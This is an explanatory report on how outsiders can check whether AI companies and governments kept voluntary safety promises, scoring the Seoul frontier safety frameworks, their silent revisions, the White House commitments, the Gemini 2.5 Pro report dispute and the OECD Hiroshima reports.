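No court will rule on whether governments and companies kept their voluntary promises, but outsiders can check. The usual method is to split a promise into small items that two people working separately would score the same way, decide in advance which evidence counts and up to what date, and then score each item. A fair checker then shows the result to the company or government and publishes its reply. This method works quickly for a promise to publish a document by a certain date, but it is almost useless for a promise to "be transparent".

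### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 make a good test case because they had a deadline and required a public document. The first 16 signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

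The document was a safety framework. Most frameworks centre on what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company has to add certain protections before going further.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, some of which are much easier to check than others.

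| Promise | How an outsider can check it | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | Look for the document and its date | Little. This is the easiest item |
| Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, with examples | Read the framework | A company can use words like "severe" without defining them |
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it | Look for a report on the tests | The company has no deadline for publishing one |
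| Not develop or deploy a model if its risks would stay above the thresholds | Wait for a company to say that a model is over a threshold | The company makes that judgement itself |
| Explain publicly any change of approach | Compare versions of the framework | The text does not say how detailed the explanation must be |
| Explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | Read the model's safety report, or ask | No deadline here either |

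### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signers had published a frontier AI safety policy when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compiled its list after the deadline. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

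Ten of the twelve companies that published something were among the original 16 signers, but publishing was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked every component and found that ten of the 16 had fallen short on at least one, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, though xAI's was a draft. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The number of original signers that kept the promise is therefore ten if publishing is enough, or six if every component is required.

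*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found in November 2025 that eight signers still had no framework, including all three Chinese signers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published a full framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai makes GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that AISI found to be only a few months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so a missing framework there matters more than one at IBM.

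### What the frameworks commit companies to

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

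A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most of them could have done much better without inventing anything, though a nuclear operator's standards may be an unfair yardstick for a young industry. The worst gaps were in the parts an outsider would need to hold a company to its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" about decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make those decisions.

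The scores cover only what companies have put in writing. A company may be more or less careful in practice than its document suggests. The researchers also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was.

### How the promises have changed

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks as long as they say so publicly and give their reasons. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how well companies meet these conditions. He traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold or the strength of an obligation. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

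Of 392 material changes in companies' revisions to their commitments that came with some explanation, 64% were missing from the explanation or mentioned only vaguely, as when a company says it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which ones. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figure is 30%. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

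An early version of OpenAI's framework made a promise directly relevant to government testing, to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes left this out. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, the last of which made 44 material changes. That looks like a clear breach of the Seoul promise to explain changes.

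Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure makes the revisions look worse than they were because it excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, the share falls to just under half. Another reason for caution is that language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's framework was one of those they coded.

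The most important change is to the promise to stop. In Seoul the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some had made pausing depend on competitors' actions.

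The clause that lets a company's approach "evolve" is about how companies meet the agreed outcomes, so a company would be stretching it to claim permission to abandon one. None of the four has announced that a model was over its threshold and released it anyway, so this is more accurately described as withdrawing a promise than breaking one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

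California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice asks signers for a changelog. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

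### Scoring what companies do

The most careful scoring of companies against promises to a government covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored 16 companies on these questions, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

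The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper gives this average as 22.9% in another place, which can't be right, since none of the other five scored above 67%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

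Some points were too easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated audio and images. Other questions, such as whether a company "advances privacy", were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step. Some scores may also be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and for seven of the eight commitments the companies had never promised to publish any.

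For the broader AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Companies could use the survey to fill gaps in the public record, which they could not do in the White House study. But the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how a company got its grade. The institute also campaigns for much stricter regulation. The grades may still be right, but a sceptical minister would want a second source.

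| Study | What it scored | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies against the 2023 White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | The 16 original signers against the Seoul promise | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve frameworks against practice in high-risk industries | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
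| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' overall safety practices, to June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

The scores can't be compared across rows. Anthropic got 80% in the White House study and 34% for its framework because the first score measured whether it had taken certain steps, while the second measured how its plans compare with those of a mature industry. The rankings are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both the White House study and the index, despite the different methods.

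### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and added details of its tests on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they objected to the delay and Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had tested the model.

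Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. It had earlier said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow at the full launch, although hundreds of millions of people could already use the model. Google then told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

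The text supports Google on more points than the letter suggests. It requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. It commits them to considering outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so AISI's testing after the release was not a breach. It sets no date for publishing the results, so the five-week delay was bad practice but not clearly a broken promise.

Google's position is weakest on its promise to explain whether governments take part in testing. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google did not answer this question, and Google's updated report that month mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google answered only after five months and an open letter, so at best it kept the promise late.

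Other companies have avoided the reporting promises in different ways. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so this excuse may well be valid. The commitments would have been better if they had defined deployment as the day the public gets access and required the report on that day.

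### The Hiroshima reports

Companies can also report on themselves through the framework the OECD introduced at the Paris summit. The G7 had asked the OECD for ways to monitor how companies apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework is a questionnaire that follows the code's 11 actions and covers subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents.

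Nineteen organisations took part in the first batch of reports, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. Organisations that develop, supply or use advanced AI can all report. They can now do so at any time, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In its next review, the OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, but does not certify the answers. Being listed is not an endorsement either, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The G7 wanted monitoring, but the result is closer to a collection of organisations' own accounts of what they do. These accounts have some use, because when a company describes its safeguards publicly, employees, customers and journalists have specific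 claims they can dispute.

The questions, even as updated in May 2026, do not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard is meant to reduce which risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that a company could therefore file a complete report without naming a single risk. The paper recommends asking which risk each safeguard is meant to reduce and having companies report against a fixed catalogue of controls, which would let readers compare companies with each other and from year to year.

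### Scoring a government

Nobody seems to score governments' summit pledges in this way, although the method would be the same. In Seoul, for example, ministers discussed shared thresholds for severe AI risks on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed. The UK government announced that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, civil society and academia, for discussion before the Paris summit. This pledge can be split into three items, and people might wrongly add a fourth.

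| Item | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments developed proposals for thresholds | Not shown | No joint set seems to be public |
| Companies, civil society and academics took part | Not shown | Companies wrote thresholds into their own frameworks, but separately |
| Governments discussed the proposals before February 2025 | Not shown | They may have done so privately |
| Governments agreed on shared thresholds | Not promised | They still had none in December 2026 |

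The White House study counted missing evidence as zero when it scored companies. By the same rule, the governments score zero out of three. They could reply that they did work they did not publish, or that the companies' frameworks were the proposals. They could also correctly say that an ambition is not a promise, and they presumably chose the word "ambition" for that reason.

The same summit's plan for a network of institutes would score much better, since the Network launched six months later. Setting up a forum does not require anyone to say how much risk is too much. The threshold pledge was also weak because the countries made it jointly. No single government had to write a draft, so none can be said to have failed to write one. A pledge is easier to score when it names one state and one task. For example, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 British election campaign that he would "require"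 leading AI companies to share their safety tests. More than two years later Britain has no such law, so that promise remains unkept.

### What public evidence cannot show

All these methods depend on what companies and governments choose to publish. The eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights may include some that have excellent security but sensibly avoid describing it. The most important Seoul promise, not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, takes effect only when the company itself concludes that its model is too dangerous. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls every part of this arrangement self-referential, because the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

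Independent auditors with access to the inside of a company could close part of this gap. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to bring them in, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by then, but learning whether the auditor found anything will be harder unless the companies have to publish the findings.

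It is harder still to tell whether a promise changed anything. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have prompted it. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The first companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69% and the second group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the companies had promised.

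Some signs suggest that the Seoul commitments had an effect. xAI's draft framework is dated 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and have not published a framework. But Z.ai signed and has not published one either, and companies that already planned to write a framework were probably more willing to sign. The deadline may also have affected when xAI wrote its framework but not how it builds models.

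A better test would need a record of what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. The hosts of the next summit could ask for both the record and the report, starting with any new promise companies make in Geneva.
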